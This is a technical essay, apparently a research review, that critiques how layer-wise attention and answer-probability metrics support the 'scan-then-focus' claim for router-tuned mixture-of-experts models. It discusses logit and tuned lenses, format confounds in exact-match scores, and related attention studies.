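Relative change exaggerates small starting values in APG even more than in CAG, because probabilities can be so much smaller than sums of attention. Take one layer and two prompts:

| Prompt | Answer's probability, untuned → tuned | Relative gain | Plain difference | Difference in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.000001 → 0.0001 | +9,900% | +0.000099 | +4.61 |
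| B | 0.20 → 0.60 | +200% | +0.40 | +1.10 |

After tuning, the answer still has a probability of only 0.01% in prompt A but has become the most likely continuation in prompt B. The average relative gain for the two is 5,050%, nearly all of it from prompt A. Prompt A's starting probability is about a twentieth of what each token would get if the probability were spread evenly over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. A high starting probability also limits the relative gain, so an answer that starts at 0.50 can't gain more than 100%.

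In many models, probabilities are this small at most layers. In the 28-layer model studied in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the target word's probability stayed near zero through layer 21, and the curves separated only after that. An APG computed from such probabilities would divide by nearly zero at three quarters of the layers.

Averaging changes in log-probability (here the natural logarithm) avoids the upward bias of averaged ratios. But it doesn't reduce the influence of small probabilities, so a rise from 0.000001 to 0.0001 counts as much as one from 0.01 to 1. The plain difference in probability has the opposite weakness, since it barely reflects anything that happens before the answer becomes likely.

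Rank is the answer's place when all tokens are sorted by score. It was one of nostalgebraist's original measures, and it can show an answer moving from 20,000th place to 50th while its probability is still negligible. But an answer in first place may have a probability of 0.9 or of 0.05. A mean rank also depends mostly on the prompts where the answer ranks very low, so the median is safer. Researchers who report when an answer "appears" must choose between the first layer at which it reaches a given rank and the layer after which it stays there. Gupta and colleagues tried both and found similar patterns.

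### Tracking both answers to the Moon question

None of these measures shows what happened to "Neil Armstrong". In a counterfactual context, a researcher can track the context answer and the parametric answer together and take the gap between their log-probabilities. The total in softmax cancels, which leaves the difference between two scores:

$$g_\ell = \log p_\ell(\text{Paul}) - \log p_\ell(\text{Neil}) = z_\ell(\text{Paul}) - z_\ell(\text{Neil}),$$

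where $z_\ell$ is the score before softmax. A positive gap means that "Paul" is ahead, and changes in the scores of other tokens don't affect it.

The following numbers are invented, for a model with 16 layers before and after tuning:

| Layer | "Paul", untuned → tuned | "Neil", untuned → tuned | Relative gain for "Paul" | Gap, untuned → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 → 0.00004 | 0.00002 → 0.00008 | +300% | −0.69 → −0.69 |
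| 8 | 0.0004 → 0.004 | 0.001 → 0.01 | +900% | −0.92 → −0.92 |
| 12 | 0.05 → 0.20 | 0.10 → 0.10 | +300% | −0.69 → +0.69 |
| 16 | 0.20 → 0.85 | 0.60 → 0.05 | +325% | −1.10 → +2.83 |

The relative gain peaks at layer 8, where tuning has made both names ten times as likely but has not changed the gap between them. Tuning on short answers could plausibly produce the same rise just by teaching the model to open with a bare name instead of a sentence such as "The first steps were taken by". The shift from parametric knowledge to the context appears only at layers 12 and 16, and the relative gain does not distinguish those layers from layer 4.

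The gap can be large even when both names have negligible probabilities, so the researcher should report those probabilities with it. The parametric answer should be the one that this particular model gives without the passage, and if it might open with either "Neil" or "Armstrong", the researcher should add the two probabilities. A third answer can also score higher than both. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* deals with this by subtracting the score of the strongest rival token. But at an early layer that token may be a comma, in which case the difference has little to do with where the answer came from.

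*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) adds a control that would suit the Moon prompt well. The paper tracks two conflicting facts that a model learned in training, along with the average for the five most likely other tokens. If that average rises as much as the two facts do, the layer is sharpening its predictions in general. The paper also measures before and after each attention and feed-forward block, which narrows a rise down to half a layer.

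### When the answer becomes readable

Suppose that the probability of "Paul" rises from 0.001 at layer 10 to 0.30 at layer 12. An attention head may have copied the name from the passage at layer 11 or 12. Alternatively, the name may have reached the final prompt token by layer 6 in a form that the output matrix can't decode, and the later layers only converted it.

The original post already raised the second possibility. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing information, and the lens would then show nonsense. In one of the post's examples, a text repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the top prediction only in the very last layers. The lens alone can't show whether the model arrived at the word that late or had already encoded it in a form the lens couldn't read.

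To look for information that the output matrix misses, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the answer from the state. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) did this with Gemma-2-9B on analogy questions. The probe's probability for the correct answer typically rose at earlier layers than the logit lens probability did. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a more extreme case in Llama-3.1-8B when naming a country's capital. At layer 2 of 32, a nonlinear probe scored 0.396, while the logit lens scored 0.056.

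A successful probe doesn't prove that the model has worked out the answer by that layer. If the state at layer 2 identifies France, a flexible probe could learn for itself that France goes with Paris. Belrose and colleagues give this as a reason not to train on correct answers. Their *tuned lens* trains on the model's own final output instead. For each layer it learns a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ that adjust the state before the usual reading:

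$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(x) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell x + b_\ell).$$

Training brings the resulting probabilities as close as possible to those at the last layer, without changing the model. Belrose and colleagues wanted to replace the logit lens because it often ranked the input token first in more than half of the layers of the models BLOOM and OPT-125M. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it systematically favoured some words over others, by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small Pythia model and a much larger one differed by only 0.0068 bits.

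The choice of lens changes what the early layers appear to contain. Using the tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues found that the top guess at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time. They conclude that models begin with statistical guesses and refine them as context accumulates. With the logit lens, however, the top guesses in the early layers came mostly from outside the thousand most common tokens.

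The common words may come from the tuned lens and not the model, since a lens that can read little from a state does best by predicting frequent words. Gupta and colleagues tested this by retraining the lens with the influence of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent guess in the early layers, though they tested only that word.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* and other 2026 work give little reason to trust the logit lens at early layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, uses only the last ten layers and treats the readings as a "decodability signal", not as causal evidence. An APG curve that starts at layer 1 calls for at least as much caution.

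A researcher comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can use the same tuned lens for both. With separate lenses, differences between the lenses could be mistaken for differences between the models. Belrose and colleagues applied a lens trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, and the lens did about as well as one trained on Vicuna. Neither of those is a mixture-of-experts model, so a researcher studying OLMoE would need to check whether a lens also transfers between its versions.

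An answer can also become readable and then disappear. *CoRect* (2026), a study of conflicts between context and parametric knowledge, describes 282 cases in which the correct answer ranked high at some layer but the model answered something else. In 154 cases the correct answer appeared in the middle layers and was lost later, and in 128 it stayed on top until the very end. The paper attributes this to parametric knowledge suppressing the right answer. That may be right, but some of the late reversals could come from the lens, because Belrose and colleagues found that the statistics of the states often change sharply at the last layer. Either way, a high reading for "Paul" at layer 12 doesn't mean the model will give that answer.

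### How predictions form over depth

Csordás and colleagues studied what the later layers do, mostly using Llama 3.1 70B and ten maths problems. From about the middle of the model, the logit lens readings moved towards the final output, and their five most likely tokens increasingly matched the final five. The lens works better at late layers anyway, so this is weak evidence by itself, but measurements that don't use a lens changed at the same depth. Layers in the second half added much less to the state relative to its length, and skipping one of them had little effect on the processing of later tokens, but it did affect the current prediction. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the next-token probabilities.

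This bears directly on APG, because if the second half of a model refines whatever answer it's going to give, the answer's probability will rise there whether the answer came from the passage or from parametric knowledge. Bai and colleagues report a substantial gain in the deeper layers, but one would expect a late gain from any tuning that makes the correct answer more likely at the output. To test whether the rise depends on the context, a researcher could run the same questions without the passage and see whether the parametric answer's probability rises over the same layers.

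Gupta and colleagues describe a pattern closer to scan-then-focus, but in probabilities rather than attention. On multiple-choice questions, the valid options reached the top ranks in the first half of the model, and later layers reordered them. In three of the four models, all but Llama 3 8B, the layer where this shift appeared in the tuned lens matched the result of an intervention that did not use the lens. The prompts contained four solved examples, which show the model what form an answer takes. An open-ended question, like the one about the Moon, has no short list of options.

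The two papers' results on difficulty can both be right, although they seem to disagree, because they concern different things. Gupta and colleagues looked at when a token becomes readable and report that harder predictions need more depth. Words like "the" became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. Csordás and colleagues looked at which layers affect later processing. They found that the model did not rely more on its later layers for questions with more reasoning steps or for harder maths problems. A late rise in an answer's probability is therefore poor evidence that the model did more reasoning to reach it.

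### Putting the attention and probability curves together

Suppose context attention at the final prompt token peaks at layer 10 and the probability of "Paul" climbs at layer 13. This order doesn't establish that the attention retrieved the name and so raised its probability. Probability nearly always climbs late, so an attention peak in the middle layers would come first even if it contributed nothing. The attention at layer 10 might have been on "Eagle", or "Paul" might have reached the final token through the question's tokens. Tuning could also have changed the states at layer 5 in a way that raised both curves separately.

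Even the order is uncertain with CAG and APG, because small denominators can determine where each one peaks. In the invented table, APG peaks at layer 8, where the probability of "Paul" rises by only 0.0036, compared with 0.65 at layer 16. The unscaled curves are the right ones to compare for questions of order, separately for each model.

The opposite order would be more informative, because information moves only forward through the layers. If "Paul" had already become more probable than "Neil" at layer 8, the attention peak at layer 10 could not have caused the change. When the attention peak comes first, researchers can test whether it mattered by blocking that attention and checking whether "Paul" still becomes more probable than "Neil".

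## The experiment behind the scan-then-focus claim

The gain curves come from a project by Bai and colleagues, who mainly wanted to know whether some experts in a mixture-of-experts model specialise in using the context, and whether training only those experts would make a model follow its documents more reliably. They measured attention and answer probability afterwards, to explain why their method worked. The two versions of the model they compared may therefore differ in more than how they read a passage.

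### Finding experts by retraining the routers

Earlier researchers looked for specialised experts by counting how often the router selects each one on a given task. Bai and colleagues argue that these counts are misleading, because developers usually train mixture-of-experts models under a load-balancing constraint, which pushes the router to use all experts about equally. This keeps training stable and efficient, but the router can end up sending a token to an expert that isn't the best match.

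Their method, *Router Lens*, therefore begins with router tuning, on questions whose answers depend on a supplied passage. Then they run the tuned model over the training data and compute a *context-dependence ratio* for expert $i$ in layer $\ell$:

$$r_i^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{1}{L_j}\sum_{t=1}^{L_j}\frac{\mathbb{1}[\text{router selects expert } i \text{ for token } t]}{k}.$$

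Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $L_j$ is the number of tokens in example $j$, and $k$ is the number of experts that each token activates. OLMoE activates 8 of 64 experts, so even use would give each expert a ratio of 1/64, or 1.6%. An expert that the router selected for every token would reach 1/8, or 12.5%. Bai and colleagues call the experts with the highest ratios in each layer the *context-faithful experts*.

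The ratio counts an expert's selections over all tokens, most of which are ordinary words in the passage, and doesn't subtract how often the untuned router already selected that expert. It therefore doesn't measure faithfulness, despite its name. An expert that mainly processes common words in encyclopedia articles could rank high both before and after tuning. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) uses the same rule after training routers on examples that state a user's preferences, and there the rule picks out experts for personalization. The rule finds whichever experts a tuned router uses most on its task, so evidence that experts with a high ratio help a model use context has to come from other experiments.

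### Scores before and after router tuning

Bai and colleagues tuned four open models on five question-answering datasets. Three have ordinary passages: SQuAD, Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. The other two have counterfactual contexts. NQ-Swap consists of Natural Questions passages edited to contain a substitute answer, which counts as correct. The experiment used 3,000 of its examples for training, 746 for validation and 1,000 for testing. ConfiQA chains several real-world facts together and changes the entities in them. The experiment used its subset with multiple changes per passage.

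The main score is *exact match*, the percentage of questions for which the model outputs the reference answer and nothing else. The table shows this score before and after router tuning.

| Model (active experts per token) | SQuAD | NQ | HotpotQA | NQ-Swap | ConfiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B (8 of 64) | 26.6 → 80.5 | 18.3 → 62.4 | 27.0 → 60.4 | 28.1 → 76.4 | 38.7 → 76.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite (6 of 64) | 25.2 → 83.6 | 25.9 → 65.1 | 30.8 → 61.7 | 27.4 → 82.2 | 19.1 → 75.3 |
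| MiniCPM-MoE-8x2B (2 of 8) | 45.8 → 80.5 | 35.1 → 61.1 | 38.9 → 60.7 | 42.8 → 71.7 | 38.6 → 65.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B (2 of 8) | 21.1 → 49.6 | 19.6 → 44.0 | 25.5 → 57.0 | 16.3 → 64.1 | 12.3 → 67.6 |

Every score rose by 22 to 58 points, a very large gain for a method that leaves every expert and attention head unchanged. Router tuning also did little damage elsewhere. After router tuning on NQ-Swap, OLMoE's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 50.5 to 48.0, while training all of its parameters on the same data cut it to 32.1.

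Bai and colleagues also tuned the routers of OLMoE and MiniCPM on one dataset and tested the models on another. The tuned models consistently beat the untuned ones, which they take as evidence that the routers had learned something general about using context. However, a plot of how often each example activated the context-faithful experts showed a separate cluster for each dataset, so the routers did not use one pattern for all reading tasks. The improvement across datasets might come from something simpler than better use of context, such as a tendency to give short answers.

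### The curves and the "1964" example

Bai and colleagues took the layer measurements on OLMoE and MiniCPM, using the NQ-Swap test set. They plot Context Attention Gain (CAG) and Answer Attention Gain (AAG) at every layer, but describe the results without giving values. In both middle and deep layers, the tuned models attended more than the untuned ones to the context, and in particular to the answer's tokens. Answer Probability Gain (APG) rose substantially in the deeper layers, which Bai and colleagues attribute to the added attention.

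The idea of two stages comes mainly from individual examples. In the main one, the answer in the passage is "1964", and OLMoE gets the question wrong before tuning and right after it. The paper shows the gain in attention for each token of the passage at a middle layer (6 of 16) and a deeper one (12). The gain covers much of the passage at layer 6 and concentrates on the most important parts at layer 12. An appendix adds six more examples.

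The text presents the interpretation as a hypothesis ("We hypothesize") and says the model "appears to 'think twice'". The wording is firmer in the abstract, which says the analysis "reveals" that these experts progressively amplify attention to relevant information, and in an appendix, which refers to "the observed 'think twice' phenomenon". The evidence fits the cautious wording better. Seven examples at two layers can illustrate a pattern, but the paper doesn't explain how the examples or layers were chosen. The averaged curves show the change between two models, not how widely either model spreads its attention.

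A new choice of experts can change attention only at later layers, so anyone repeating the experiment can check their setup by measuring CAG at the first layer. Attention there happens before any expert has run, so CAG must be zero, apart from rounding. If it isn't, the two models have received different prompts or the code has a mistake.

### Removing the selected experts

Bai and colleagues tested whether the tuned models depended on the selected experts by setting those experts' weights to zero and rerunning NQ-Swap. Exact match fell by 73.2% for OLMoE and 44.2% for MiniCPM. Bai and colleagues don't say in the text whether these are percentage points or shares of the tuned score. OLMoE dropped from 76.4 to 3.2 if they are points, or to about 20.5 if they are shares. MiniCPM dropped from 71.7 to 27.5 or about 40.0, respectively. Either way, both models scored lower than their untuned versions.

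So the tuned models depended heavily on these experts, but possibly for much more than reading a passage. The selected experts are the ones the tuned router uses most. MiniCPM activates only two experts per token, and if both are masked, the feed-forward block adds nothing to that token's state, which could ruin performance on almost any task.

As a comparison, Bai and colleagues masked an equal number of the experts that the original router preferred, and the scores fell less. We would expect this even if no expert specialised in context, because the tuned router uses those experts less often, so masking them removes less of the computation. A fairer comparison would mask enough other experts to remove the same total weight. Testing the masked model on questions without a passage would also help. If it failed those too, the experts would be important in general, and their importance on NQ-Swap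 would be little evidence that they specialise in context.

The second half of the paper offers another way to judge the selection. Bai and colleagues fine-tune only the context-faithful experts and compare the result with an earlier method that selects experts using the untuned router. Their method has the higher exact match in 17 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, but its average lead across all 20 is only 0.8 points. On NQ-Swap with OLMoE, the earlier method scores higher, 91.4 to 90.5. Selecting experts with the tuned router seems to help a little, but much less than the masking figures suggest.

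### Tuning fewer layers, and the correlation of 0.95

To check whether the attention pattern depended on one particular set of retrained routers, Bai and colleagues trained a series of models on NQ-Swap, tuning the routers of only the first few layers and varying how many. The scores rose as they tuned more layers and then levelled off. They report the same "think twice" pattern across the series, so it doesn't depend on retraining every router. But all the models started from the same parameters and learned from the same short answers, so anything else they learned from tuning would also appear throughout the series.

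They then compared the gain in attention to the answer with the gain in performance, and found a correlation of 0.95. The models in this comparison are related variants, and tuning more layers can raise both quantities without one causing the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four variants score 50, 62, 70 and 76, and that their answers average 12, 8, 5 and 4 words. Score and answer length then have a correlation of −0.99, stronger than the one in the paper. A high correlation across such a series can't show which of the changes improved the scores.

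Bai and colleagues also tuned the router of one layer at a time. Tuning a single early layer substantially improved OLMoE, while MiniCPM hardly improved. They suggest that OLMoE responds more because it has more experts and activates more of them per token.

Tuning a single layer would also allow a sharper test of the hypothesis. If a researcher tunes only the router at layer 12, attention in layers 1 to 12 does not change, because attention at layer 12 comes before that layer's experts. If the model still improved on NQ-Swap, the improvement could not have come from a broader scan in the middle layers.

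### Short answers could produce the same gains

The untuned models' exact-match scores are suspiciously low. It is hard to believe that Mixtral, with 47 billion parameters, can find the answer in a SQuAD paragraph only 21.1% of the time. Much of the shortfall is probably due to it answering in full sentences. The prompt asks for "the correct answer" but doesn't specify a length. Tuning on thousands of short answers would teach a model to give just the name or date.

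Exact match gives such a sentence no credit. The paper's other score, F1, gives partial credit by combining the share of the output's words that are in the reference answer with the share of the reference answer's words that are in the output. If the model replies "The first steps on the Moon were taken by Paul" and the reference is "Paul", the reply scores 0 on exact match. Its F1 is 0.22, because the standard scoring removes "the" and only one of the remaining eight words matches the reference.

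On NQ-Swap, untuned OLMoE has an exact match of 28.1 and an F1 of 40.5. Exact matches contribute 28.1 of the F1 points, so the other 71.9% of outputs contribute 12.4, an average F1 of 0.17 each. A correct 11-word sentence would score about the same against a one-word reference answer. After tuning, exact match is 76.4 and F1 is 77.8, so the outputs that still fail exact match average only 0.06. Those outputs have almost no words in common with the right answer, while many of the untuned model's inexact outputs may contain it. The averages don't show how many, because a few near misses such as "Paul Smith" would raise F1 as much as a larger number of long, correct sentences.

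The scores on ordinary passages also suggest that untuned OLMoE didn't fail on NQ-Swap mainly because it relied on parametric knowledge. If it had, it should do better on Natural Questions, where the passage and the model's knowledge usually agree, but its exact match is 18.3 there and 28.1 on NQ-Swap. DeepSeek and MiniCPM also do worse on Natural Questions, and only Mixtral does better. This comparison is rough because the two datasets contain different questions, and the names and dates in NQ-Swap are probably easier to match exactly. Running the NQ-Swap questions with their original passages would make it a fair one.

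Bai and colleagues also tried the method on Gigaword, a dataset of very short news summaries. OLMoE's score on BLEU, which penalizes words that aren't in the reference summary, rose from 1.9 to 15.9. Its score on METEOR, which puts more weight on covering the reference, rose only from 35.5 to 38.0. MiniCPM's BLEU rose from 1.8 to 11.6, while its METEOR fell slightly, from 35.6 to 34.8. With the method, both models seem to have left out unnecessary words while covering about the same content, though Bai and colleagues count the results as a consistent improvement in summarization.

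A change in answer format could also produce the layer curves. If the tuned model replies with just the name, it has to predict "Paul" at the final prompt token, while an untuned model that replies in a full sentence only has to predict "The" there and can retrieve the name later. This difference would make the name more probable at that token in the tuned model, and it could also raise attention to the answer there. Both gains could therefore appear even if the two models relied on the passage equally.

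A simple control for this is to add "The first steps on the Moon were taken by" to the end of the prompt for both models, so that the name is the natural next word, and then recompute the curves. If the gains shrink sharply, most of them came from the format.

### The replies to the objection

Bai and colleagues also tested another possible explanation for the gains, that the new experts are simply better at reasoning. They ran OLMoE and MiniCPM on CounterFact, a set of simple questions with counterfactual contexts that require no complex reasoning. Router tuning raised OLMoE's exact match from 24.1 to 100 and MiniCPM's from 37.0 to 99.8, so better reasoning is unlikely to explain the gains. The near-perfect scores also show that the tuned models almost always follow a false passage, since an exact match requires the right name as well as the right form. It remains unknown how often the untuned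 models already followed the passage but phrased the answer differently.

A second check could have answered that question. Bai and colleagues used another language model, Qwen3-32B, to judge whether OLMoE's answers were correct regardless of their exact wording. But they report these judgments only for three fine-tuned versions, one with all parameters trained and two with selected experts trained, and all three had already learned to give short answers. The judge's scores were 2 to 5 points above exact match, but this doesn't show how large the gap would be for a model that answers in sentences. To answer the question, the same judge would have to score the untuned and router-tuned models.

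Format is unlikely to explain everything. NQ-Swap's training examples reward the passage's answer over the remembered one, and the routers probably learned something from that. Without changing any parameters, rewriting the prompt to stress the context raises untuned OLMoE's exact match on NQ-Swap from 28.1 to 46.1, and adjusting the output probabilities to favour the context raises it to 55.9. So the original experts can already produce more than half of the gain. But the gap between F1 and exact match shrinks here too, from 12.4 points to about 5, so some of the improvement may again come from shorter answers.

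### Gains without a retrieved passage

Router tuning also helped on MemoTrap, a task without retrieved context that tests whether a model recites text memorised in training when it shouldn't. OLMoE's accuracy rose from 56.6 to 89.0 and MiniCPM's from 63.5 to 86.4. Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that the method works beyond context-dependent tasks. The result also weakens the claim that the gains on tasks with passages come from experts specialised in context, because the same kind of training produces large gains without a passage.

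A defender of the original claim could reply that resisting memorised text is closely related to following a passage, since both require the model to favour its prompt over its training. The personalization results allow a similar argument, because the training data that Islam and colleagues used states the user's preferences in the prompt. Of the 111 internal features they found to be specific to the personalized version of OLMoE, 85% responded mainly to the text that states those preferences. Tuned routers might therefore improve attention to instructions in general, including attention to retrieved passages.

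A control model would help separate these possibilities. Someone could tune OLMoE's routers on short-answer questions without a passage, then compute CAG, AAG and APG on NQ-Swap. If the resulting curves resembled the published ones, the published curves would mostly reflect how models learn to answer. If the new curves stayed flat, the case for context-faithful experts would be much stronger.

### What later researchers have done with the method

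Bai and colleagues published the paper in November 2025 at EMNLP, a major language-processing conference. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of the three gain curves or a later paper that uses CAG under that name. Han and colleagues measure attention to the passage, but at one layer of one model and without a before-and-after comparison. Islam and colleagues reuse the two training stages and the rule for selecting experts, but study internal features instead of attention. In their tests, router tuning accounted for most of the gain in Qwen3, while training the selected experts contributed more in Mixtral.

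In *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out that existing methods, including this one, often change several things at once, and they test these choices one at a time. On maths and on classifying users' requests, training experts alone gave an average score of 68.6%, and training the routers as well gave 68.1%. They did not train routers alone, and neither task involves retrieved passages, so this doesn't contradict the gains on NQ-Swap. Another of their results supports the reasoning behind Router Lens. Scores fell as they enforced load balancing more strongly during fine-tuning, from 68.5% without it to 58.6% at the strongest setting.

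### Ordinary models trained with and without documents

The closest independent evidence on attention comes from Uzunoglu and colleagues, who compared Qwen3 models fine-tuned with and without relevant documents. The model sizes they used have no routers or separate experts. The training questions were multiple-choice and covered law, health, economics and psychology. The version trained with documents saw eight short ones with each question. The comparison avoids the format problem because both versions trained on the same questions and answers, so a difference in attention between them can't come from one having learned to answer more briefly.

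In Qwen3-1.7B, the version trained with documents gave significantly more attention to the context in layers 4 to 16 in all four subjects. The paper shows a similar middle-layer pattern for three of the four other model sizes trained the same way. Attention to the context therefore does rise in the middle layers in at least one controlled setting, and the rise doesn't require context-faithful experts.

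The comparison has a weakness of its own, which is that the baseline is a model trained without documents and not the untuned model. The accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, averaged over the four subjects, shows why this matters:

| Training | Test documents support the right answer | Test documents support a wrong answer | No test documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 25.0 | 39.7 |
| Questions only | 68.3 | 32.2 | 40.8 |
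| With irrelevant documents | 68.5 | 32.2 | 40.6 |
| With relevant documents | 79.6 | 17.7 | 37.0 |

With supporting documents, the two versions in the attention comparison differ by 11.3 points. About half of that gap arises because training on questions alone made the model worse at using documents than it was before tuning. Some of the difference in attention may likewise come from a fall in that version rather than a rise in the other. Training with irrelevant documents had almost the same effect on accuracy as training with none, so the change depends on the documents being useful, not just on longer prompts.

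The table also shows that when the test documents supported a wrong answer, the model trained with relevant documents was right only 17.7% of the time, the lowest of the four. The same tendency to follow the documents would raise a model's score on NQ-Swap, which counts the false answer in the passage as correct.

This experiment supports only the first half of the scan-then-focus hypothesis. Attention to the context is higher in the middle layers, as a scan would produce. But Uzunoglu and colleagues measured the total attention on all documents without separating the evidence from the rest, so their results can't show whether deeper layers then focus on the evidence.

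## Testing whether attention goes from broad to narrow across layers

The scan-then-focus hypothesis can be read in three ways. On the weakest reading, a model's attention is broader in the middle layers than in the deep ones. A stronger reading adds that the narrow stage depends on the broad one, so the model would answer worse without the broad stage. The strongest reading treats both stages as steps of reasoning, as "think twice" suggests. Recorded attention weights can test only the claim about breadth. Researchers have to block attention and see how the answer changes to test whether one stage depends on the other.

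Most of the evidence on attention breadth comes from dense models rather than mixture-of-experts models, and from papers on finding or shortening relevant text. The papers use different metrics, several of which don't measure breadth.

### Why the gain curves leave the question open

Context Attention Gain (CAG) and Answer Attention Gain (AAG) compare attention at one layer with attention at the same layer of the untuned model. The hypothesis is about how attention differs between layers of a single model, and a larger gain at one layer doesn't necessarily mean more attention there.

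Both gains measure the amount of attention, not how widely it spreads. A head that puts 0.40 of its attention on a passage may put it all on one word or spread it over 200.

Bai and colleagues' token-by-token plots for the "1964" example have a similar limit because they also show gains. If those gains are relative, like CAG, a tuned model that doubled every token's weight at layer 12 would show a gain across the whole passage, even if nearly all its attention was on "1964".

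CAG and AAG do contain some information about focus when read together. Here are two invented prompts at one layer:

| Prompt | Context attention | Answer attention | CAG | AAG | Answer's part of context attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 → 0.45 | 0.03 → 0.045 | +50% | +50% | 10% → 10% |
| B | 0.30 → 0.36 | 0.03 → 0.09 | +20% | +200% | 10% → 25% |

Context attention rises more for prompt A, but the model's focus within the passage doesn't change. For prompt B, context attention rises less, but the focus shifts towards the answer. For a single prompt, the answer's share of context attention changes by a factor of (1 + AAG)/(1 + CAG), which is 1 for prompt A and 2.5 for prompt B. This formula doesn't work for gains averaged over many prompts, because a ratio of averages differs from an average of ratios. Even for a single prompt, it describes the effect of tuning at one layer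 and doesn't compare layers.

### Where the attention falls, and how many tokens share it

A direct test needs two numbers for each layer. The *evidence share* is the fraction of context attention that falls on the evidence:

$$\text{share}_\ell = \frac{\sum_{k\in E} w_\ell(k)}{\sum_{k\in C} w_\ell(k)},$$

where $w_\ell(k)$ is the weight that the final prompt token gives to token $k$ at layer $\ell$, $C$ is the set of context positions and $E$ the set of evidence positions. The last column of the table above is an evidence share, with the answer's tokens as the evidence.

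The *effective number of tokens* measures breadth. The researcher first divides each weight by the context attention, so that the results sum to 1, then takes the exponential of their entropy:

$$p_k = \frac{w_\ell(k)}{\sum_{j\in C} w_\ell(j)}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{k\in C} p_k \ln p_k\Big).$$

If the model spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens, the effective number is 100. If it puts half on one token and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining 99, the effective number is about 20.

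Neither number is enough alone. The following cases all have a 100-token passage in which five tokens are evidence:

| How the model distributes its context attention | Evidence share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all 100 tokens | 5% | 100 |
| Half over the five evidence tokens, half over the other 95 | 50% | 44 |
| Half on one evidence token, the rest evenly | 52% | 20 |
| Half on a full stop outside the evidence, the rest evenly | 2.5% | 20 |

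Attention is equally narrow in the last two rows, but only one of them fits the hypothesis. The full stop could be an attention sink inside the passage. The hypothesis therefore predicts that the effective number falls *and* the evidence share rises between the middle and deep layers.

Both numbers ignore how much attention the passage gets in total, so a layer's context attention belongs next to them in any table.

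### Deeper layers favour the evidence

Liu, Amjad and colleagues (2025) give the clearest layer profile in *SELFELICIT*, a method that uses a model's own attention to find the important sentences in a passage, marks them in the prompt and then asks the question again. They recorded attention just before the model produced the first token of its answer, and averaged it over the heads in each layer and then over the tokens in each sentence. They report *relative attention*, the attention per token in the evidence sentences divided by the attention per token in the whole context. This equals the evidence share divided by the evidence's fraction of the tokens, so if the evidence is a tenth of the passage and gets 40% of the context attention, its relative attention is 400%.

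The models came from the Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, and the questions from four datasets. In all three families, attention in the deeper layers strongly favoured the evidence, even when the model then answered wrongly. These models have no separate experts and had no router tuning. So if attention in the tuned OLMoE also shifts towards the evidence in deeper layers, this may be a general pattern in language models.

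Liu and colleagues also tested how well attention in each quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's layers picks out the evidence in HotpotQA. Their score, AUROC, is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen evidence sentence gets more attention per token than a randomly chosen other sentence, so guessing would score 50.

| Layers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| First quarter | 59.0 |
| Second quarter | 74.8 |
| Third quarter | 91.7 |
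| Last quarter | 91.0 |

The two OLMoE layers that Bai and colleagues plotted, 6 and 12 of 16, fall in the second and third quarters. The rise from 74.8 to 91.7 is consistent with attention moving towards the evidence between those depths. The score doesn't rise further in the last quarter, so the final layers don't single out the evidence any better.

This is good evidence that attention shifts towards the evidence sentences, but AUROC depends only on how the sentences rank by attention. A layer that gave each evidence token 1.01% of its attention and every other token 0.99% would score 100, although its attention would be almost even. The relative attention curves show that the preference is large in the deeper layers, but they don't measure how broad the attention is. A model could favour the evidence sentences as a group while spreading the rest of its attention over a few words or a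 few hundred.

The scores also depend on how the supporting sentences were labeled. In HotpotQA, human annotators marked the sentences that support each answer. The other three datasets lack these labels, so Liu and colleagues counted any sentence that contains a correct answer, a method they admit is not rigorous. A deep layer that attends to the answer to copy it would score well under this rule even if it did not attend to the sentences that explain why the answer is right. On TriviaQA, whose passages often have several sentences with a correct answer, Llama's AUROC was only 73.3. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model concentrating on one of these sentences and neglecting the others, which would mean that a narrower focus lowered the score.

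One part of the method comes close to measuring how broad attention is. It marks every sentence whose attention per token is at least half that of the top sentence, so the proportion of text marked indicates how many sentences compete for attention. When Liu and colleagues added distracting documents to the HotpotQA passages, making them about 15 times as long on average, the method typically marked less than 10% of the text. They report that little of the marked text came from the distractors, but their paper has the placeholder "TK%" instead of a figure. They used only the deeper half of the layers in this test, so there is no middle-layer result to compare with this one.

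Marking the sentences raised Llama-3.1-8B's exact match on HotpotQA from 58.9 to 68.5, while marking the entire passage raised it only to 60.7. The model had evidently been attending to sentences without making full use of them.

### How much attention the documents still get

Luo, Cao and Luo (2025) found a different pattern in *AttnComp*, which presents a method for discarding irrelevant documents before a model answers. They measured attention from the question's tokens rather than the final prompt token. For each head, they added up the weights on the evidence and averaged the sums over the question's tokens. They tested versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2 with 7 to 8 billion parameters on LooGLE, a set of long articles and questions with marked evidence sentences. In all three models, certain heads in the middle layers attended most to the evidence, while heads in the lower and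 upper layers attended less.

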